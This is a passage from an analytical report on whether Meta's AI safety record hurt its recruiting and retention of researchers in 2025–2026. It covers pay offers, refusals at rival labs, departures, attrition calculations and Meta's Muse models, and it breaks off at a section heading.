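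The recruits said very little about why they joined. Pang and the four who signed that Friday did not answer Bloomberg's requests for comment. Beyer talked about pay he said he was not getting. Gross praised the company he was leaving and wrote that he expected "miracles to follow" there, according to CTech's *I expect miracles*. The article doesn't explain why he left. None of the recruits in the table is known to have said publicly that Meta's safety record had worried them, or that higher pay had overcome such worries.

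### How rivals responded

Bosworth complained that Altman was "countering all these offers" and so creating a small market for a few very senior people. In that kind of market, the price depends on what the two richest bidders will pay. If OpenAI offers a researcher $20 million a year to stay, Meta has to offer more, whatever the researcher thinks of its safety record.

Chen told staff in a memo that OpenAI's executives were also "recalibrating" pay more generally and looking for other ways to reward the people they most wanted to keep. According to The Information, OpenAI's share-based pay had already grown more than fivefold in the previous year, to $4.4 billion, which was more than its revenue.

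By December, Chen was playing down the money, saying that OpenAI kept people more through their belief in its direction and its chances of being first to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) than by matching Meta dollar for dollar. He had also begun sending restaurant soup to researchers he hoped to hire from Meta. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes other companies also hiring from Meta and from each other.

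Apple did not try to match Pang's package, which far exceeded what it paid anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. Anthropic kept to its fixed pay levels.

As these responses show, Meta, which had a poor safety record and enormous profits, raised the cost of employing researchers in 2025 for everyone, including rivals with better safety records and much less money. This is the reverse of the hoped-for pressure, in which researchers' choices raise costs for careless companies. An AI lab that has to spend more to keep its model builders has less to spend on everything else, possibly including safety research.

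### What it cost Meta

In January Meta (2026) reported a profit of $60.5 billion for 2025 and capital spending of $72.2 billion. The total cost of the packages is not public, but the reported figures allow a rough estimate for 50 recruits. The low case assumes each recruit gets the $10 million a year that Das mentioned. The high case assumes each gets $75 million a year, which is Wired's $300 million spread over four years. The middle case assumes 5 people get $75 million a year, 15 get $50 million (roughly Pang's package, if it runs for four years) and 30 get $10 million.

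| Case | Yearly cost | Share of 2025 profit | Share of 2025 capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.5 billion | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Middle | $1.4 billion | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| High | $3.75 billion | 6.2% | 5.2% |

Meta could afford even the high case, which is certainly too high given Bosworth's and Beyer's remarks. If Meta's safety record had doubled the price of every recruit, half of the middle estimate, or about $710 million a year, would be a reputation premium. Meta's capital spending averaged nearly $200 million a day in 2025, so it spent that much on data centres and equipment in less than four days.

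The burden is shrinking relative to Meta's capital spending. In July, Meta (2026) expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year, about twice the 2025 figure. The middle estimate would be roughly 1% of the expected 2026 spending.

These sums leave out what Meta paid to bring in its leaders. The investment in Scale AI alone equals about ten years of the middle estimate, though Meta got a large stake in return. The sums also leave out the effect on existing staff. Anton warned that a public contest for expensive recruits can make these employees feel undervalued, and that Meta might have trouble keeping them.

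A bad reputation would become costly if it raised pay across the whole company. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025. If they all earned the 2024 median and wanted 10% more because of Meta's record, roughly in line with the average effects economists have found elsewhere, the premium would be about $3.3 billion a year. That is more than double the middle estimate for the 50 recruits' total pay. Meta could still afford it, but its managers would be more likely to notice. Candidates for ordinary engineering jobs also can't expect Zuckerberg to make a personal exception, so if many turned Meta down, the company would have to raise pay for thousands of people or hire weaker candidates.

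## Who refused and the reasons they gave

The most direct evidence that Meta lost researchers because of its safety record would be people who turned down its offers for that reason. Many people turned Meta down in 2025, but their reasons are harder to establish because hardly any of them spoke publicly.

### Refusals at four employers

**OpenAI.** By late July 2025 Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted by Siegler in *Meta's 'Anti-Godfather' Offers*. These figures don't show how many people refused an offer, because some may only have received a message asking whether they would like to talk. Ten hires could mean that half of those with firm offers accepted, if Meta made 20, or only one in six, if it made 60.

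Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded **Thinking Machines Lab** in February 2025. Zuckerberg offered to buy the start-up, and after she refused, he approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025), summarising a Wired report, says several received offers worth between $200 million and more than $1 billion over several years. Nobody accepted. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, only one offer reached $1 billion, and the others were between $200 million and $500 million over four years.

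Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the details were wrong and that Meta had made only "a handful of people" at TML offers, one of which was sizeable. He did not say that anyone had accepted. Other outlets reported more refusals. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer* says the whole 50-person team declined, though Meta may never have contacted most of them. The true number of refused offers was probably between a handful and about a dozen.

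**Anthropic.** Anthropic's leaders have described many refusals but have not given a number. In the July 2025 interview on The Singju Post, Amodei said he had talked to "plenty of people" who turned Meta down, including some who "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Those who wouldn't talk to him can't have been bargaining for a better offer. They may be the closest real-world equivalent to the people in Schneider and colleagues' experiment who never bid for dishonest work at any price, although they may also just have liked their jobs.

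Sutskever did not mention Meta's safety record in his public message of 3 July 2025, even though Safe Superintelligence is the company one would most expect to refuse Meta over safety. Writing after he had refused to sell to Meta and then lost Gross to it, he said the company was flattered by the attention of would-be buyers but wanted to see its own work through.

### The reported reasons

The people who stayed at OpenAI reportedly believed it was the closest to artificial general intelligence, wanted to work at a smaller company, and were wary of putting their work into a product driven mainly by advertising. A spotless safety record would not have addressed the first two reasons, since Meta would still have been a huge company with a disappointing model.

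The objection to advertising might have been related to safety. A company that sells advertising wants people to spend more time in its apps, and Zuckerberg had reportedly loosened the restrictions on Meta's chatbots to make them more engaging. A researcher who knew this could have objected because of the possible effects on users. The researcher could also have thought that selling advertisements was a dull use of superintelligence, and the *Journal*'s sources did not say which. OpenAI decided to put advertising in ChatGPT a few months later, so researchers who stayed there did not avoid it for long.

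The reasons at Thinking Machines were similar. Jacobs, in *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers*, mentions commitment to the company's mission, the wish to help shape it from within, and scepticism about using the technology mainly for advertising or shareholder returns. NDTV also mentions possible doubts about Alexandr Wang's leadership, and Outlook Business reports criticism of his inexperience in AI research. Doubts about Wang are a reputational problem for Meta, but one separate from its safety record. A researcher who thinks the boss can't judge technical work worries about wasting several years, however the company tests dangerous models.

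Loyalty probably mattered too in a company of 50 people, many of whom had followed Murati from OpenAI. But that loyalty didn't last, and in January 2026 a group of key employees went back to OpenAI within about a week, as Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*.

| Reason for refusing | Where it came up | Would a better safety record have removed it? |
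|---|---|---|
| Present employer likely to succeed first | OpenAI | No |
| Mission | Anthropic, Thinking Machines | Partly, at Anthropic |
| Loyalty and a say in the company | Thinking Machines | No |
| Expected gains on shares | Rarely stated, but likely at Anthropic and Thinking Machines | No |
| Doubts about Wang | Thinking Machines | No |
| Dislike of advertising | OpenAI, Thinking Machines | Perhaps, if the worry was harm to users |
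| Meta's safety record | No named person | Yes |

No named person in any of these accounts gave Meta's safety record as the main reason for refusing. Some may still have had this reason. Most people who refuse a job do so privately, and a researcher may not want to insult a company they might later work for. The reporters were also writing about very large pay offers and may not have asked about safety.

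Still, the absence of safety from the stated reasons is some evidence that it mattered little, because safety is a flattering reason to give. The OpenAI employees gave mostly practical reasons, even though they could have criticised Meta anonymously. Perhaps they did not think OpenAI was much safer than Meta.

Refusals by Anthropic employees are particularly hard to interpret because safety is part of the company's mission. Someone who stays "for the mission" may mean that Meta is careless, or may only mean that Anthropic's work is important. Almost all the public evidence about which they meant comes from Anthropic's own leaders.

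### Witnesses with something to gain

Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the most quoted explanation. In a podcast interview transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he said colleagues who get an offer from Meta reason that "my best-case scenario at Meta is that we make money", while the best case at Anthropic is that they affect the future of humanity and help it go well. He said the choice was not hard for him.

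The remark may not be about safety. It could mean that Meta would handle powerful AI badly, or that Meta was unlikely to build anything powerful enough to matter. Three months after Llama 4, plenty of people with no interest in safety held the second view. Mann does care about safety, and says in the same interview that he and others left OpenAI because they felt safety wasn't the top priority there. But he was speaking for his colleagues, and does not seem to have had an offer himself, since he said he would not want one "if it came to me".

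He also said he couldn't hold it against anyone who accepted, because other people have different life circumstances. This generous attitude weakens talent-market pressure, especially coming from a founder of the lab with the best safety reputation. Recruits have one more reason to refuse if they expect old colleagues to think badly of them for accepting.

Amodei had more direct evidence, because he had spoken to people who refused. But they were explaining themselves to their chief executive, and an employee who stayed for the shares, or because they didn't want to work for Wang, might well have told him they stayed for the mission.

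Amodei also had investors to think about. *'We Don't Negotiate'* (Shibu, 2025) reported the same week that Anthropic was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion. In the Singju Post interview, Amodei said he had always told investors that talent matters most, and that a lab with better people could do for $100 million what others needed $1 billion to do. Investors who believe that will pay more for a company whose employees can't be hired away with money.

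Amodei's claim that Meta had caught "a lot fewer people" from Anthropic is still probably true. Only two of the recruits named that summer came from Anthropic, compared with eleven from OpenAI. But he didn't say how many offers there were, and in that answer he didn't mention a sum. The $100 million in Burleigh (2025), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, came from earlier reports about Meta's offers, so some of the people who turned Meta down may have been offered much less.

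Murati had her own reasons to publicise refusals. Palazzolo reports in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* that once every researcher with an offer had declined, Murati sent her staff a flattering news report about Meta's failed recruiting attempt. This must have been good for morale, and anyone still wavering would have found it more awkward to accept an offer knowing that their colleagues had declined.

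Meta had the opposite incentive. Having a large offer refused is embarrassing, so Stone had good reason to describe the offers as few and mostly modest.

### What a refusal cost

Amodei and Mann both described staying as putting the mission before money. For an employee with enough shares, staying may have served both.

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic held a 0.05% stake in the summer of 2025, half of it vested. By moving to Meta, this researcher would have forfeited the unvested half. The table does not include the effect of dilution, which shrinks each stake when a company issues new shares.

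| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Whole stake | Unvested half |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $31 million | $15 million |
| August 2025 (deal not yet complete) | $170 billion | $85 million | $43 million |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $190 million | $95 million |
| Mid-2026 | $965 billion | $483 million | $241 million |

If Meta offered the researcher $100 million over four years, refusing looked like a large sacrifice at the March valuation, when the researcher's Anthropic equity was worth $15 million. At the August valuation, the equity was still worth $57 million less than the offer. Leaving aside salary, the two are equal when Anthropic is worth $400 billion, a valuation it passed within a year. By the middle of 2026, the researcher who stayed was about $141 million better off on paper. The valuations come, in order, from Burleigh, Shibu, Fortune (2026) and a later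 Fortune article.

Dilution makes little difference to this. If new shares had reduced the stake by a fifth, the unvested half would still have been worth $193 million in mid-2026, nearly twice Meta's offer.

Nobody could be sure of this in July 2025, and Anthropic's shares were much harder to sell than Meta's. But employees had good reason to be optimistic. Amodei said in his interview that the company's revenue had grown tenfold in each of the previous two years, and from $1 billion to more than $4 billion a year in the first half of 2025. A researcher who believed that Anthropic would greatly affect the future probably believed that its shares would be worth a lot.

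By contrast, a recent hire might have held a 0.002% stake, worth about $1.2 million in March 2025 and $19 million in mid-2026. For that person, refusing $100 million would have been a real sacrifice at every valuation in the table, and good evidence of principle, or at least of a strong dislike of Meta. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else has published how many shares the people who refused held.

The same problem applies to Thinking Machines. Investors valued it at $12 billion before it had released a product, so a 1% stake was worth $120 million on paper. Start-up shares commonly begin to vest only after a year, and the company was about six months old when Meta made its offers. On those terms, anyone who left would have lost all their shares. The company's actual terms aren't public, but an employee who refused $200 million from Meta may have given up far less than that after accounting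 for the shares they kept.

### Two refusals that did not last

Matt Deitke was 24 when Meta approached him. He had dropped out of a doctoral program at the University of Washington and worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, where he helped develop a chatbot that handles images and sound as well as text. In November 2024 he co-founded Vercept, a start-up with about ten employees that was building AI agents, programs that carry out open-ended tasks by themselves. The company had reportedly raised $16.5 million.

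Meta reportedly offered Deitke $125 million, and he declined. Zuckerberg then met him in person and doubled the offer to $250 million over four years. Deitke accepted, and the news was public by mid-July 2025.

If the first offer also ran for four years and only the pay changed, the lowest sum Deitke would accept was between $31 million and $63 million a year. But meeting Zuckerberg could have persuaded him that the job was better than he had thought. He may also have been willing to accept $130 million and held out for more.

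Deitke had an obvious reason to refuse at first that was unrelated to safety, since he had a young company to run and co-founders who depended on him. His change of mind rules out only an objection to Meta that no offer could overcome. It is equally consistent with a higher offer overcoming doubts about safety and with ordinary haggling. We would need to know what he told Zuckerberg when he declined to distinguish between the two.

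Andrew Tulloch knew Meta far better. He had worked there for 11 years before moving to OpenAI in 2023, where he helped train several of its main models, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. Siegler adds that OpenAI had nearly hired him years earlier, and that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, says Tulloch stayed at Facebook because of money. Tulloch later co-founded Thinking Machines with Murati.

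In the summer of 2025 he was Zuckerberg's chief target there. He turned down a package that could reportedly have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, but only with top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Stone called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". Siegler thought it especially damning that someone who had worked at Meta for so long would not go back for that much.

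He returned to Meta that October. A Thinking Machines spokesperson said he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons", according to Reuters. TNW's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) said in April that he had reportedly received the $1.5 billion package, but in September the same outlet wrote that nobody had disclosed the sum he accepted. The September account is safer, because the April one seems to confuse the offer he refused with the one he took.

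Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules in August 2025, after Tulloch had refused to join Meta and before he joined in October. Meta's public record on child safety was therefore worse when he joined than when he refused. If that record had been his main objection in July, he would have had more reason to object in October. Something else probably kept him at Thinking Machines that summer, though he may have had safety concerns that better terms outweighed.

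He left Meta in September 2026, less than a year after joining. Albergotti reported that he had put off leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new family of open models and AI assistant. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that he was going to Anthropic. Neither company had confirmed this when TNW covered the story.

No outlet has reported why he left Meta for Anthropic, although the move is what people who believe in talent-market pressure would hope to see. InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) says that his new job is to make Anthropic's models train more efficiently and handle users' requests better, work that every frontier developer needs. Anthropic was also the best-paying company in AI by then. He may have given up a lot of unvested Meta shares, but a new employer can make up for that, and giving them up wouldn't show that he left over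 safety, a reason he never stated.

Other founders of Thinking Machines have joined Meta. By April 2026 Meta had hired five of its founding members, by TNW's count. *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* reports that *Business Insider* counted seven. Luke Metz followed in August. Apart from Tulloch, it isn't clear which of them had refused offers in 2025, so they may not all have changed their minds. In the summer of 2025, Siegler wrote that there were many people Zuckerberg "literally can't pay" to join. Thinking Machines seemed to prove him right, but within a year it had become one of Meta's main sources of recruits.

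Reversals like these probably get more attention than they deserve. Several outlets report it when a researcher who turned down a very large offer later joins Meta, but none report that a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI who refused in July 2025 is still refusing. Researchers who keep refusing are more likely to have had an objection that money could not overcome.

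## Who left Meta, where researchers went and what the team built

Some of Meta's recruits may have accepted its money despite doubts, or learned something alarming after they arrived. They could still resign, though they would forfeit their unvested shares. A fair number of well-known people have left Meta's AI division since August 2025, but none appears to have blamed its safety record.

### The exits of August 2025

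Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI after less than a month each at MSL, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Christian's *The AI Researchers That Mark Zuckerberg Lured to Work for Him*, which draws on a Wired report, also reports the departures of Rishabh Agarwal, a researcher who had joined a few months earlier, and Chaya Nayak, a longtime Meta product manager who went to OpenAI.

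Only Agarwal publicly explained why he left. He called it a tough decision, given the "talent and compute density" of TBD Lab, but wrote that after seven and a half years at Google and Meta he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk", meaning a risk to his career.

Verma and Knight gave no reason for leaving Meta. The timing would fit a reaction to Meta's chatbot rules, which Reuters had published on 14 August. It would fit equally well if they missed their old colleagues or OpenAI made them a good offer to return.

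The headlines also overstated these exits. A Meta spokesperson told Wired that during intense recruiting some people "will decide to stay in their current job", which suggests that at least one of the recruits had barely started. According to The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Meta counted Knight as the only active member of TBD Lab to have left, out of a division of thousands. According to TipRanks' *Employees depart Meta Superintelligence Labs months after launch, BI reports*, Business Insider counted at least eight departures from the whole division, but most were veterans who had helped develop Meta's AI infrastructure.

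The complaints reporters heard were about how Meta ran the division. A former insider told the *Financial Times*, in *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, that bureaucracy frustrated some recruits, as did having to compete for computing power and other resources they had been promised. Others disliked how Wang led. Meta replied that it believed TBD Lab had more computing power per researcher than anyone else in the industry.

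Shengjia Zhao reportedly threatened to return to OpenAI soon after joining Meta. Four people familiar with the matter said Meta responded by giving him the title of chief scientist, though its spokesman, Andy Stone, said Zhao had been a leader of the lab from the start. If the story is true, it shows how much power a single researcher had over Meta. Zhao could perhaps have demanded stricter testing of new models, but he reportedly received a better title instead.

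### Job cuts, and the departures that followed

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in MSL, from FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but not from TBD Lab. Most measures of retention count layoffs in the same way as resignations, although people who are laid off did not choose to leave.

Yann LeCun confirmed the following month that he would leave at the end of the year. Reuters' *Meta's chief revenue officer Hegeman leaves to launch startup* (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that LeCun was planning his own company. He has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta had just invested billions in them. He is also one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, so he is very unlikely to have left because Meta took that danger too lightly.

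Ruoming Pang left Meta for OpenAI in February 2026, about seven months after leaving Apple. He does not seem to have said why. He must have given up most of his pay package, reportedly worth more than $200 million, though OpenAI may have made up the loss. Pengchuan Zhang, a research scientist at Meta, announced on 24 February that he was also joining OpenAI, where he would work on robotics and world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

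Jiahui Yu is the most important departure among the people Zuckerberg named in his June 2025 memo. He helped set up TBD Lab and led its work on models that handle images, sound and video. *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, says he announced in August that he was leaving to found a start-up. He wrote that he wanted to put all his effort into something crucial to humanity's future that hardly anyone was exploring.

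That description would fit an AI safety start-up, but also many others, and Yu did not say what his company would do. He said he was proud of his team and its models, and he did not criticise Meta.

| Person | Left | Next | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Knight | August 2025 | OpenAI | None |
| Avi Verma | August 2025 | OpenAI | None |
| Rishabh Agarwal | August 2025 | Not announced at the time | A different kind of risk |
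| Chaya Nayak | August 2025 | OpenAI | None reported |
| Yann LeCun | End of 2025 | Own start-up | Pursuing a different approach to AI |
| Ruoming Pang | February 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |
| Pengchuan Zhang | February 2026 | OpenAI | Robotics and world models |
| Jiahui Yu | August 2026 | Own start-up | A neglected problem crucial to humanity's future |
| Andrew Tulloch | September 2026 | Anthropic, reportedly | None |

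Five of these nine people went to OpenAI, whose safety grades were only somewhat better than Meta's. Researchers leaving Meta over safety would more likely have chosen Anthropic, but only Tulloch reportedly went there.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the best-known resignation over safety in 2026. It seems to have come the day before Tulloch told his colleagues he was leaving Meta, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese report on Tulloch's exit. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, who are also the most likely to resign over it. The number of protest resignations at a company is therefore a poor measure of how careful it is.

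### How many of the eleven remain

Yu seems to be the only one of the eleven researchers and engineers in the June 2025 memo whose exit has been reported. As many as ten may still be at Meta, but nobody appears to have published a count, and a less famous engineer could have left unnoticed.

SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, puts yearly attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. At that rate, a group of eleven would lose about one person in 14 months, the length of Yu's stay, so the known losses among the eleven, at least, look normal. 智东西, however, took his departure, together with Pang's and Zhang's, as a sign that Zuckerberg's attempt to keep people with enormous pay was failing.

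Normal losses are still a little surprising, because these researchers get far more offers than an ordinary engineer, which should make them more likely to leave, but also have far more to lose by leaving before their shares vest, which should make them less likely to. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that several prized recruits had quickly left Wang's operation, so the eleven may have been less likely to leave than the rest. Meta was also still able to replace people, and hired Luke Metz in the month that Yu left.

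### Retention before the hiring drive

The most widely quoted comparison of retention at AI labs comes from an earlier report by SignalFire (2025), published that May. Among people who had joined at least two years before, 80% at Anthropic were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

Meta's 64% figure is nearly useless for judging its AI researchers. SignalFire relied on self-reported LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately, so the figure includes people who sell advertising or moderate posts. It also covers the period from November 2022 to spring 2023, when Meta laid off about 21,000 people. All the data predates MSL, so it can't show how the 2025 recruits behaved.

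Three months later, data from the same firm were much more favorable to Meta. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that two engineers had joined Meta over the past year for each one who left. Meta had compared poorly with Anthropic, but this study compared it with companies such as Tesla, which was losing more engineers than it gained.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Differences in company size explain some of the imbalance. If labs of 2,000 and 500 people each lose 2% of their staff to the other, 40 people move one way and 10 the other, so the ratio is 4 to 1 even though the departure rates are equal. SignalFire acknowledged that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team made some imbalance likely,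 but found its scale striking.

DeepMind's contracts may have helped it retain researchers. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that DeepMind was enforcing agreements that made some departing researchers wait six to twelve months, while still receiving full pay, before joining a competitor. That wait could deter a researcher who expects the field to change completely in a year.

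### Arrivals, departures and the effect of growth

Newer data cover the period after Meta's hiring drive. Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the movement of skilled workers, followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It used public information compiled in August 2026 and left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) published the main results and noted that Zeki may have undercounted because some people leave little public trace.

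Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves. In 2025 it was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. The ratio depends on hiring as well as on leaving, so a company that grows quickly will have a high ratio even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's. Anthropic's ratio was about seven times Meta's, but that doesn't mean it was seven times better at keeping people.

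Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them, a tenth of their staff. The first wants to double in size, so it hires 1,100 people, or 11 for each one who left. The second wants to grow by 10%, so it hires 200, or 2 for each one who left.

The effect of growth can be removed with a little algebra. Let H be the headcount at the start of the year, D the number who leave, R the ratio and g the growth rate. The company hires R × D people and loses D, so its headcount rises by D × (R − 1). That must equal g × H, which gives

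yearly attrition = D / H = g / (R − 1)

Zeki found that research and engineering headcount had grown by roughly 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Anthropic's annual attrition was therefore about 1.52 / 21, or 7%, and OpenAI's about 0.97 / 4.7, or 21%. OpenAI's rate was thus about three times Anthropic's, whereas the raw ratios suggest nearly four times. Anthropic's 7% is also not far below the 9% that SignalFire gives for engineers in general. Most of Anthropic's 22-to-1 ratio therefore comes from hiring rather than exceptional loyalty.

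The two-year retention rates provide a rough check. A company that still has 80% of its recruits after two years has lost about 11% a year, assuming a constant rate.

| Company | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Implied yearly loss | Arrivals per departure, 2025 (Zeki) | Yearly growth (Zeki) | Implied yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 | 152% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 | 97% | 21% |
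| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | Not published | 27% | Unknown |
| Meta | 64%, whole company | 20% | 3 | Not published | Unknown |

The two methods use different people and different years, but they agree that OpenAI lost staff considerably faster than Anthropic.

The calculation is imprecise because Zeki's growth rates appear to be yearly averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. Anthropic's attrition would be about 5% if it grew by 100% in 2025, and about 10% if it grew by 200%. The order of the two companies is probably still right, because OpenAI's attrition would have been as low as 7% only if its headcount had grown by just 34% that year.

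The formula also divides departures by the number of people at the start of the year, which overstates attrition at a company that more than doubles its headcount by December. Dividing by average headcount instead gives about 4% for Anthropic and 14% for OpenAI. These lower figures still make both companies look better at keeping staff than they are, because many of their employees had only just arrived and people seldom leave a job in the first few months.

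Meta hired three technical staff for each one who left, so its attrition rate would be half its growth rate. Across the sector, research and engineering hiring grew by 23% a year. If Meta's technical staff grew at that pace in 2025, it lost about 12% of them, compared with 21% at OpenAI. Meta would have had to grow by 41% to lose as large a share as OpenAI did. So Meta may well have kept its researchers better than OpenAI, despite a much lower ratio of hires to departures and a worse safety record.

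### Where DeepMind's researchers went

Zeki also traced where people went after leaving Google DeepMind, which is a better test of reputation because they all came from the same employer. In the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI.

Meta's reputation had worsened since the summer of 2025 because of the chatbot rules and the court defeat in March. Meta still attracted 50% more people than OpenAI and almost as many as Anthropic, the lab with the best safety grades, so its reputation clearly did not stop people in this group from choosing it.

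Meta's safety record may still have hurt its hiring. Zeki's results do not include how many posts each company was trying to fill or how much it offered. If Meta approached twice as many people as Anthropic and fewer accepted, many people turned it down. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that aggressive recruiting by Meta and Microsoft, with cash-heavy offers, was one cause of the departures. That account is consistent both with researchers having doubts that money overcame and with their having none.

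The same people also mentioned low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. None of these reasons concerned safety.

DeepMind's decline is further evidence that other things matter more to most researchers than a lab's safety record. DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Its safety record did not collapse in those years, and its grade in the AI Safety Index rose between the first two editions. But the work changed as Google tied the lab more closely to its Gemini models. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined an AI research lab before 2023 were suddenly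 being asked to build products.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, thinks the publication rules may have taken away one of DeepMind's main attractions. Stern found that biologists accepted lower salaries in exchange for the freedom to publish, which makes this easy to believe. But many of the researchers who left went to companies that also keep much of their work private, so the rules can't fully explain the departures.

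### Why Anthropic did so well

Anthropic led on all of these measures, and SignalFire has since put its job offer acceptance rate at 95%. It is the best example of a good safety record appearing to attract researchers, but it had several other advantages that could also explain these results.

In its 2025 report, SignalFire gave reasons such as autonomy, flexible working and the popularity of Claude, but did not mention safety. Nolan added safety in her article on the report, using Jan Leike as the example. She also named Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby, two former Google researchers who had joined Anthropic, but did not indicate that safety was their reason.

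Comparing the labs offers some evidence that technical success and the prospect of valuable shares aren't enough to keep people. OpenAI had rising shares and the most famous product in the industry, but SignalFire's data show that it lost a third of its recruits within two years. DeepMind kept almost as many people as Anthropic with no prospect of a stock-market listing and a distinctly lower safety grade, so a lab could also retain people without Anthropic's reputation for safety.

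Timing gives the safety explanation some support. SignalFire's analysis covers 2023 and 2024, before most of the rise in Anthropic's value and before Claude became a serious rival to ChatGPT among businesses. People who stayed through those years had less obvious financial reasons to stay than those who stayed later. Many early employees had also followed the founders out of OpenAI or joined because they shared the founders' worries about AI, and a company with many such people should have high retention for a while.

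By 2026 Anthropic could attract researchers with its strong models, reputation for safety, very high pay and shares that had risen more than fifteenfold in little over a year. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, moved there from DeepMind in June 2026, and two colleagues from the AlphaFold project soon followed. Any of Anthropic's attractions could have been decisive for them.

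Dario Amodei seems to doubt that the mission fully explains Anthropic's success in hiring. Axios reported second-hand that he worries about people who come for the money. The report still deserves some weight because such a worry runs against his interest, and in public he had cited his employees' loyalty as evidence of their commitment. If he is right to worry, Anthropic's success in hiring is becoming a worse measure of how much researchers value safety, and its rivals have less reason to think that copying its safety practices would help them recruit.

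### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta's new team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, nine months after Zuckerberg announced the division. It can work with images as well as text, use software tools and coordinate several AI agents on a task. According to 智东西, it scored 52 at launch on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. Muse Spark's score put it between two Anthropic models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

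Muse Spark was a strong recovery for Meta, which had been unable to finish Behemoth a year earlier. The company released Muse Image and Muse Video in July, and by September it had added a very cheap coding agent and an assistant that can send emails and shop online for its user.

*The future of Meta Superintelligence*, written in July by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI and computer chips, argued that Meta had the best chance of catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI and was the only large challenger on course to be world-class in data, computing power and talent. Meta would hardly have earned that verdict on talent if it had scared off most of the good researchers, but the verdict was a forecast, and SemiAnalysis admitted that Meta was not yet at the front.

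Meta introduced Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026. In November Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points, against 65 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Muse Spark scored 52 in April, but the two Meta scores are not comparable because Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index from time to time. The 21-point gap with Claude Fable 5.2 is more informative, though it would probably be smaller for Muse Wonder Full.

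Meta did better on price. Its small Muse Ember model scored 36 in November at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task, and Artificial Analysis called it the cheapest model at that level.

Researchers' refusals to join Meta are only one possible reason its team was still behind after 16 months, despite its money and computing power. The very best researchers may have stayed at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Meta also started from a failed model, reorganised repeatedly and lost Pang and Yu, while its rivals kept improving. Anthropic and OpenAI could build each new model on the last one, with teams that had worked together for years, and Meta would have lacked that advantage even if nobody had turned it down.

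## Whether hiring pressure changed Meta's safety practices

Even if some researchers avoided Meta because of its safety record, that would make AI safer only if the company responded by improving it. Meta changed its safety practices in 2026, partly for the better, but new laws and more capable models explain most of the improvement more easily than hiring pressure does.

### Two more report cards

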